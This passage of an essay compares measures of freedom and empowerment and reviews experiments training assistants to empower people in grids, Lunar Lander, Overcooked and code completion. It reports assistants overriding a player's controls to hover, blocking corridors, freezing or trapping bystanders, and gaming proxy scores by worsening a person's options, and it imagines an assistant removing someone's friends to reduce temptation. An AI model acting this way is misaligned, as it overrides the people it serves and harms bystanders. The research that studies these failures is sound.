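The formula follows from four axioms, three of them standard in the theory of choice under uncertainty. The fourth, *Set Betweenness*, requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then A and B combined are no better than A and no worse than B. Under this axiom, how much temptation lowers a menu's value depends only on the most tempting option, so twenty equally tempting desserts are no harder to resist than one. Gul and Pesendorfer accept that temptation might increase with the size of the menu, but leave this out to stay close to the standard model. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini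 (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, object that the axiom rules out plausible forms of temptation.

Set Betweenness also rules out the value of flexibility. The traveller with uncertain tastes valued {train, ferry} at 10, {train} at 7 and {ferry} at 5, so the combined menu was better than either small one. Most people probably want some options kept open and others removed.

Someone who measures freedom by counting options could accept all this and say that the hamburger adds to the person's freedom while making them worse off. But Cote argues that temptation can reduce freedom itself.

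### Options a person can't bring themselves to take

In Cote's example, Willy and Regina each have four ways to spend an evening: job applications, logic problems, an essay, or drinks with friends. Both have urgent deadlines and have resolved to work. Regina nearly always does what she resolves to do, while Willy nearly always ends up at the pub. They have the same options, so they are equally free by a simple count, but Cote thinks Willy is less free because work is less *accessible* to him.

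Cote's solution counts each option as the probability that the person would succeed in taking it if they intended to. The options then form a fuzzy set, which is a set whose members can belong to it partially. If Willy has a 30% chance of doing any work he intends to do, his four options count as 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9. If his friends leave town and he can then work without difficulty, he loses an option, but his count rises to 3.

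Unlike the measures based on behaviour, this one fully counts a ferry that nobody takes, as long as anyone who tried to take it would succeed. It would weight the option of refusing to stand on a bus in Montgomery by the probability that a passenger who meant to refuse would go through with it.

Empowerment normally ignores weakness of will, because Salge and colleagues define its probabilities by setting each action from outside. This assumes that Willy starts his essay. We can include his weakness by treating his intention as the input and his action as the output. The comparison below is new and assumes that Willy goes to the pub whenever he fails to work.

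| Chance of working if he intends to | Cote's count | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 1 (Regina) | 4 | 4 |

Without the pub, every entry would be 3, so a very weak-willed Willy gains on both measures when his friends leave. If Willy succeeds eight times in ten, his empowerment rises but his score on Cote's count falls.

Carter had considered a similar scheme but rejected it because he thought we couldn't tell which desires constrain people without judging which purposes are worthwhile. Cote replies that this version refers only to intentions and probabilities. It applies equally to a workaholic who can't make herself take a holiday.

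People who think that only interference by others reduces freedom may say that Willy's weakness comes from himself. Cote answers that other people can cause or exploit such weakness, for example by waving cocaine under an addict's nose. Another objection is that temptation makes working less pleasant, not less available. Cote replies that some people value the struggle against temptation, yet it still makes them less likely to succeed. We also can't count only the options a person is certain to carry out, since nobody is certain to carry out anything.

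Changes of mind are harder to deal with. Cote notes that people who break a resolution have often first persuaded themselves that, say, one cigarette won't hurt. If that counts as a new intention, the smoker did what they intended, and the measure doesn't detect the weakness. If the original resolution counts instead, someone who abandons an essay to visit a sick friend also seems less free. To separate these cases, we have to judge which changes of mind are reasonable, so the measure may depend on values more than Cote suggests.

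### How many options should an assistant offer?

Temptation pulls people towards particular options. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham consider people who simply become more likely to choose wrongly as the menu grows. An assistant that maximises empowerment offers as many options as it can, because k reliable options are worth log₂ k bits. An assistant that maximises their goal-based measure of power offers about

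k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

options, where β measures how reliably the person picks what they want and ζ is the exponent in the power formula.

The result assumes that one person faces k actions, each leading with certainty to a different outcome, and that each outcome is one possible goal. The person gives the option they want a weight of e^β and every other option a weight of 1, then picks at random in proportion to these weights. They therefore get what they want with probability

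C = e^β/(e^β + k − 1)

If β is 0, they pick at random. Since C is the same for every goal, power is log₂(k × C^ζ). Adding an option raises k but lowers C. The two effects balance when e^β + k − 1 = ζk, which gives the formula for the best menu size. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best size is 6.4, or about six options.

| Options offered | Chance of getting the one wanted | Power in bits | Empowerment in bits |
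|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 | 6.64 |

The best number of options depends heavily on both ζ and β. With ζ = 2, it is about 2 for β = 1, 19 for β = 3 and 147 for β = 5. With β = 2, it is about 13 for ζ = 1.5 and 3 for ζ = 3, and if ζ is 1 there is no limit. Heitzig and Potham's symmetry argument for ζ = 2 is a weak basis for deciding how many choices people should have.

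The result also depends on how people make mistakes. If someone errs one time in ten however long the menu is, C never falls below 0.9, and a longer menu always gives more power. When a well-organised timetable lists a hundred trains, fewer than 93 in every hundred passengers board the wrong one.

Empowerment also has a best menu size if we again treat the person's intention as the input. With β = 2, the best size is five options, which gives 0.68 bits. The limit therefore does not come mainly from adding goals. An empowerment maximiser keeps adding options because the usual calculation leaves out mistakes.

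An assistant that does allow for mistakes may become intrusive. Suppose Willy succeeds in working eight times in ten. With ζ = 2, the sum inside the power formula is 2.92 with the pub (1 + 3 × 0.8²) and 3 without it, so the assistant would have a reason to get his friends out of town. As Cote points out, Willy might object to losing the chance to overcome temptation.

### Asking "are you sure?"

An assistant can guard against some mistakes without removing any options. Heitzig and Potham analyse a person who wants the assistant to do either A or B, but gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time. The assistant commits to acting once it receives an order and k − 1 confirmations. If any confirmation fails, the process starts again.

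All k answers are right with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ and wrong with probability εᵏ. Otherwise the person has to start again. If each answer takes one step, and each step multiplies the value of success by γ, the person's capability for the goal is

C = γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ[1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ])

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 10%, C is 0.891 if the assistant obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. The assistant therefore asks once, which cuts the chance of eventually doing the wrong thing from 10% to about 1.2%.

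More mistakes do not always justify asking more questions. If 30% of answers are wrong, the assistant does best to ask twice, but at 48% asking once is best again because the answers contain so little information. An empowerment maximiser has no reason to ask at all, and if it discounts later steps, it obeys right away.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. That is reasonable for slips of the finger, but a person who has misunderstood what A does will confirm the order every time the assistant asks. Willy will probably also say yes if he is asked at the pub door whether he is sure.

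### Controls that do the wrong thing

In another kind of failure, a person does exactly what they meant to do and gets something else. Take again the clerk who issues the right ticket nine times in ten and otherwise closes the window. If someone secretly swaps the labels on the train and bus ticket drawers, neither information measure changes:

| | Labels correct | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
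| Goal revelation | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Chance of getting the vehicle wanted | 90% | 0% |

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this for goal revelation, the information that events give an observer about a person's goal. Their proof covers any number of equally likely goals, provided that the same events can't satisfy two of them. Suppose the results are shuffled among the goals, so that pursuing each goal now produces what pursuing another used to produce. Revelation stays the same, but if pursuing one goal never used to achieve a different one, the chance of success falls to 0 for every goal.

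Reddy, Levine and Dragan had noticed the problem in the design of keyboards and other controls (*First Contact*, 2022). Shuffling the letters on a keyboard doesn't change the mutual information between keys and typed characters, because each key still produces its own character. They suggested also measuring how much knowing the current situation helps an observer predict the user's next command. They assumed that confusing controls make people's commands more erratic, which would lower this second quantity.

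In a test of the idea, 12 people used a mouse to move a cursor to a target. The software rotated every movement by the same angle, initially chosen at random, and then adjusted that angle to raise the combined score. People got much closer to the target with the adjusted angles than with random ones. But the software tended to settle on either a normal mouse or a completely reversed one.

Reddy and colleagues explain that a reversed mouse is easy to understand and correct for. This suggests that scrambled controls do most harm while people don't know about them. A traveller who discovers that the labels are swapped can ask for the bus when they want the train, which restores their 90% chance of success. Empowerment therefore describes what people could achieve after learning how the controls work. That may be good enough for a keyboard, but it is less adequate for a vote or an operation,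 where there may be no second attempt. If someone swapped the labels at random each day, there would be nothing to learn, and empowerment would fall to 0.

Cote's count also falls after the swap, from 1.8 (0.9 for each of the two options) to 0, because a traveller who intends to take the train never gets it. Cote uses a similar case against Carter, who discounts each option by the overall probability that somebody will prevent it. In this case, an enemy reads your mind and blocks only what you intend to do. Any given option is open most of the time, so Carter's total is high even though you hardly ever succeed.

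The plain count avoids the problem by assuming that people get what they choose, since an opportunity set doesn't distinguish between choosing the train and getting it. Suppose a traveller at the ticket office would have to ask for the bus to get the train. Before we can count the traveller's options, we have to decide whether the train is one of them. It isn't if an option has to be something the person could knowingly choose.

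Cote discusses a case from Garnett in which you wake up in a room locked with a padlock. You don't know the combination, but nothing prevents you from dialling the right numbers, so it is hard to say whether leaving is one of your options. If there are a thousand combinations and you have one try, Cote's count gives leaving a value of 0.001.

Empowerment is 1 bit if the table describes the actual lock, because one of the thousand actions opens the door and, under the formula, you can take that action half the time. If the table instead averages over all the combinations you think possible, every action has the same small chance of working, and empowerment is 0. Averaging accounts for ignorance but not false beliefs. A traveller who trusts the swapped labels is sure that the old table still applies, and empowerment calculated from that table is also 0.9 bits.

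## What happened when assistants were trained to empower people?

Since 2020, researchers have trained assistants to empower others, mostly in small simulated worlds. Channel capacity is usually too slow to compute at every step of training, so most researchers maximised something easier to estimate. Some of these substitutes avoid faults that empowerment has, and some introduce new ones.

### Counting the places a person could end up

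In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) put a simulated person on a grid with blocks too heavy for the person to move. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see which square the person wanted to reach. It sampled 1,000 possible futures, counted the different final positions of the person and the blocks, and took the logarithm of that count.

The researchers compared it with assistants that guessed the person's goal from the person's movements. These are the results when four blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid:

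| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Guesses among all the squares | 50% | 2.3 |
| Counts end states | 100% | 4.8 |

The guessing assistants failed when they put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside it, which gave them no further clues. The counting assistant was slower but didn't rely on a guess about what the person wanted.

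Counting doesn't work when positions vary continuously, so in a second test Du and colleagues used the variance of the final positions in ten random futures. Twenty people played Lunar Lander, a video game about steering a spacecraft to a landing site, with a "copilot" that could override their controls. The copilot received a reward for landing, plus 0.001 times the variance. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one that had no variance bonus.

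The players agreed that the first copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control higher with it, at an average of 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that they traded some sideways control for stability. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the bonus helped people land than that it made them feel in control.

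Variance also depends on how far apart the options are, which capacity mostly ignores, so it can rank two options above ten. Two landing spots 10 metres apart have a variance of 25, while ten spots in a row, 1 metre apart, have a variance of only 8.25. Variance also rises if gusts of wind scatter the lander, even though the pilot has less control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the same amount of noise everywhere, in which case the noise adds equally to every score and doesn't change which state is best. If the noise varied between states, the copilot could be rewarded for flying into turbulence.

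Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained helpers to preserve the choices of another agent, the leader. They wanted a helper that could learn by watching, without a simulator in which to try out the leader's actions. They proposed three measures:

- *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader could reach in n steps.
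- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, given how the leader behaves.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action.

None of these three measures subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the leader's action is known, so all of them can credit the leader with variety that comes from chance. The researchers excluded variety that came from the helper's own movements. They also note that entropic choice equals the mutual information when the world has no randomness, as in their grid experiments.

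Immediate choice worked well in two harder tests. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the helper did about as well as one trained directly on the leader's reward. In the other, three helpers protected a leader from pursuers, and the leader got caught less often than with helpers trained on its reward. According to the researchers, the reward-trained helpers got feedback only when a pursuer caught the leader, while the entropy of the leader's next move gave constant feedback. That entropy is higher when the leader has several escape routes than when it is cornered and has only one sensible move. But a helper could also raise this score by making the leader's best route worse, just as delaying the train raised effective empowerment.

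### Rewarding influence instead of variety

The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* removes the credit for chance. It maximises effective empowerment, the information that a person's actual actions carry about later states. The assistant learns to estimate two probabilities for the state that follows, one that takes the person's latest action into account and one that doesn't. Its reward is

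log₂ [p(later state | current state, person's action) / p(later state | current state)]

The two probabilities are equal when the action makes no difference to what follows, so the assistant earns nothing for outcomes decided by chance.

Myers and colleagues tested this on Du's grid with up to ten blocks. With two blocks the methods did about equally well in the end, but with more blocks the new method did much better than Du's, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They also used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In a cramped kitchen the new assistant scored 91, a random one 69 and Du's 5. In a ring-shaped kitchen the new assistant scored 8.4, the random one 6.0 and Du's 5.7. There, the new assistant waited for the other cook to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full.

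The other cook was a program trained by imitation, and no people took part. Du's method did poorly, which is evidence against the stand-in measure it uses. But the two methods also differ in how they learn, so the results don't show that assistants should avoid counting options in general.

Shah and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to the original definition by approximating the channel capacity itself, assuming small actions and normally distributed noise. In one experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums, each with its own motor. When the right-hand pendulum acted to increase the left-hand one's empowerment, the left-hand one reached the upright position with much weaker motors than when each acted to increase its own. This shows that one agent can help another by acting to increase its channel capacity, but neither agent had a task in the experiment.

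### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

Coding assistants often write more than the programmer wanted. Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write only the predictable part of a program and then stop. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how probable each possible length of the actual continuation is, given the text so far.
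3. Keep the longest continuation whose probability is above a threshold, 2 to the power −η.
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

With η = 0.32, the setting in the simulations, the continuation must have a probability of at least 80%. If the next few words are nearly certain but the word after them could be any of ten, the assistant stops before that word and the programmer chooses it.

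The method estimates how unpredictable the next piece of text is, which is an upper bound on that text's effective empowerment, and leaves the unpredictable text to the person. It doesn't calculate how much influence programmers have after the assistant stops. Unpredictable text may also be unimportant. A programmer might call a variable "total" or "result" with equal probability, which counts as a full bit of choice. If the later state is the whole program, it contains the chosen name, so subtracting the remaining uncertainty would not lower the score. Cannell had warned of this problem for worlds made of text.

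In the simulations, Google's Gemma model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. It typed up to ten tokens (words or parts of words) at a time and could accept or reject each of the assistant's suggestions. Its success rate was on average 192% higher with the newly trained assistant than with one trained on the same programs in a more ordinary way. The advantage remained on a score that also penalised the amount of text the programmer had to read and write.

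Gemma had also written the programs used for training, so the assistants had learned to predict the same model they later helped. This can't explain the whole advantage, because the rival training methods used the same programs. Ellis and colleagues' method also did better than the rival methods when a different model, Llama, played the programmer.

Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which. They worked on a problem alone for 25 minutes and then spent 15 minutes with each assistant. One had the new training, and the other was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

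| | New training | Untrained, 20 tokens at most |
|---|---|---|
| People who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People clearly preferred the new assistant, although there was no significant difference in how relevant they found the suggestions. Multiplying the averages gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person with the new assistant and 21 with the other. The benefit seems to have been fewer interruptions and less text to correct. An untrained assistant that made shorter suggestions less often might have achieved some of this. The study also used a looser threshold, η = 4, which allows continuations with a probability as low as 1 in 16. For a 20-token suggestion, that is an average probability of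 about 87% per token.

### When the assistant helps one person at another's expense

An assistant that books every good meeting room for a manager gives the manager more options and everybody else fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect on 400 randomly generated 5 × 5 grids, each with a user, a bystander, an assistant and some boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards their own goal and got a new one when they reached it. The researchers trained one kind of assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal. They then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment with either of these than with an assistant that acted at random.

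| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost out: assistant maximised user's empowerment | Bystander lost out: assistant inferred user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper's range of 27% to 96% covers both kinds of assistant, and the range for those that maximised empowerment was 27% to 56%. Empowerment did no worse than goal inference in any row and did much better when the assistant was more capable. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated their movements as noise. The empowerment calculation already assumed the bystander would move at random, which gave the assistant less reason to intervene.

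The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on it. Another arranged the boxes into a narrow passage and stayed there. A third left the bystander boxed into a corner because the user's goal never appeared there. The bystander in this last case was no worse off than with an assistant that did nothing, and it counts as a loss only because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have let the bystander out.

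The percentages also depend on how the researchers generated the grids. They started the user in a tight space next to boxes, which gave the assistant something to do. We therefore can't use the rates to estimate how often real assistants would harm bystanders. But the two assistants produced very different results on the same grids, which shows that the choice of objective matters.

The experiments used a simpler quantity than the one the paper defines. The definition covers several actions and how people actually behave. The algorithm instead picks one first action at random, lets everybody move at random after that, and measures how much knowing the first action helps predict the person's position three steps later. This discounts chance and counts options the person never uses, but it leaves out the boxes and anything the assistant would deliberately do during those three steps.

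To remedy this, Yang and colleagues tried maximising the sum of the two people's empowerment. They tested this on 110 other layouts, in which people had to fetch a key before they could enter the goal. An assistant that served only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of these. The joint objective raised it in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached fewer.

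An assistant that maximises the sum of people's empowerment can still leave one person with no choice. Suppose it can raise the user's reliable options from four to nine by cutting the bystander's from two to one. The user gains 1.17 bits and the bystander loses 1, so the total rises. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* criticises earlier work on empowerment for not saying how to combine the power of several people, and its own formula gives extra weight to people with little power.

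Shah and colleagues simulated an extreme case, a flock of 100 agents in which 99 acted to increase the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader moved in the opposite direction to the others. The others lined up with one another and gave up their own freedom of direction.

### Could the tests have exposed worthless or harmful options?

The stand-ins differ most clearly in whether chance and unused options raise their scores. The comparison below applies them to the ticket office, with all figures in bits. In the first two cases, the traveller asks for the train and the red bus equally often.

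| Quantity | Perfect clerk | Clerk tosses a coin | Perfect clerk, traveller always asks for the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Log of the number of end states (Du and colleagues, grid) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropic choice (Franzmeyer and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unpredictability of the next action (Franzmeyer and colleagues, Ellis and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Effective empowerment (Myers and colleagues) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
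| Information from a random first action (Yang and colleagues) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Like empowerment itself, the proxies don't measure how good the outcomes are. Their values would stay the same if a night in a police cell replaced the red bus, as long as the traveller kept making the same requests.

Most of the tasks could not have revealed this. In Du's grid, the goal could be almost anywhere, so a square that added to the count was also one the person might want. Moving a block out of the way raised both the count and the person's chance of success. The proof by Myers and colleagues that effective empowerment helps people relies on a similar assumption. Success under these conditions shows that an assistant can create useful options when almost all options are useful.

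Lunar Lander did include a harmful outcome, since the lander could crash. But the copilot had a separate reward for landing, and the variance bonus had a very small weight. When Du and colleagues made the weight too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A hovering lander can reach more places than a landed one, so the bonus discouraged the landing that the player wanted. Myers and colleagues describe the same risk in ordinary life. A family with a new child has fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to stop people having children for that reason.

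Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the problem more directly by placing the leader's apple at the end of a dead-end corridor. The leader could reach it without help, so the helper only had to stay out of the way. When future steps had a high weight, the helper blocked the entrance if its horizon was short, because the leader would have had few options inside, but left it open if its horizon was long. The researchers also tried Du's method, which left the corridor open when it looked one or two steps ahead and blocked it at every longer horizon up to twelve. Lengthening the horizon therefore does not reliably prevent blocking across methods.

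An experiment in their appendix comes closest to testing worthless options. A helper divided three kinds of resource between two consumers, each of which used only two kinds. Consumers failed to get what they wanted about 8% of the time when the helper maximised their immediate choice or trained on their actual rewards, and 34% of the time when it handed out resources at random. But immediate choice depends on what consumers do, so a resource they never use adds nothing to it. The test therefore supports behaviour-based measures but is little evidence about measures of capacity, which would count an unused resource if the consumer could use it.

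The 2026 work gets closer in theory than in experiments. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* proves the switchboard result but doesn't train an assistant. The flask experiments by Dai and colleagues showed agents choosing unhelpfully fine detail, but those agents were increasing their own empowerment and had nobody to assist.

A direct test would be easy to add to these grids. Suppose a person sits in a locked cell on a 5 × 5 grid, and the assistant can either unlock the door or connect five lamps that the person can switch on and off from inside. Unlocking the door gives at most 25 end positions, or 4.64 bits. The lamps give 32 patterns, or 5 bits, if the person has at least five steps. An assistant that maximises capacity or counts end states would connect the lamps. One that uses Yang and colleagues' measure would unlock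 the door, but only because that measure records the person's position and leaves out the lamps. The result for effective empowerment would depend on whether the person used the lamps, because the assistant would have no reason to connect them for someone who ignored them.

The researchers could test for harm by leaving the door open and replacing one lamp with a device that gives the person a painful shock. They would also have to record the shocks, because a person who reached every goal in pain would still count as a complete success on the tasks used so far.
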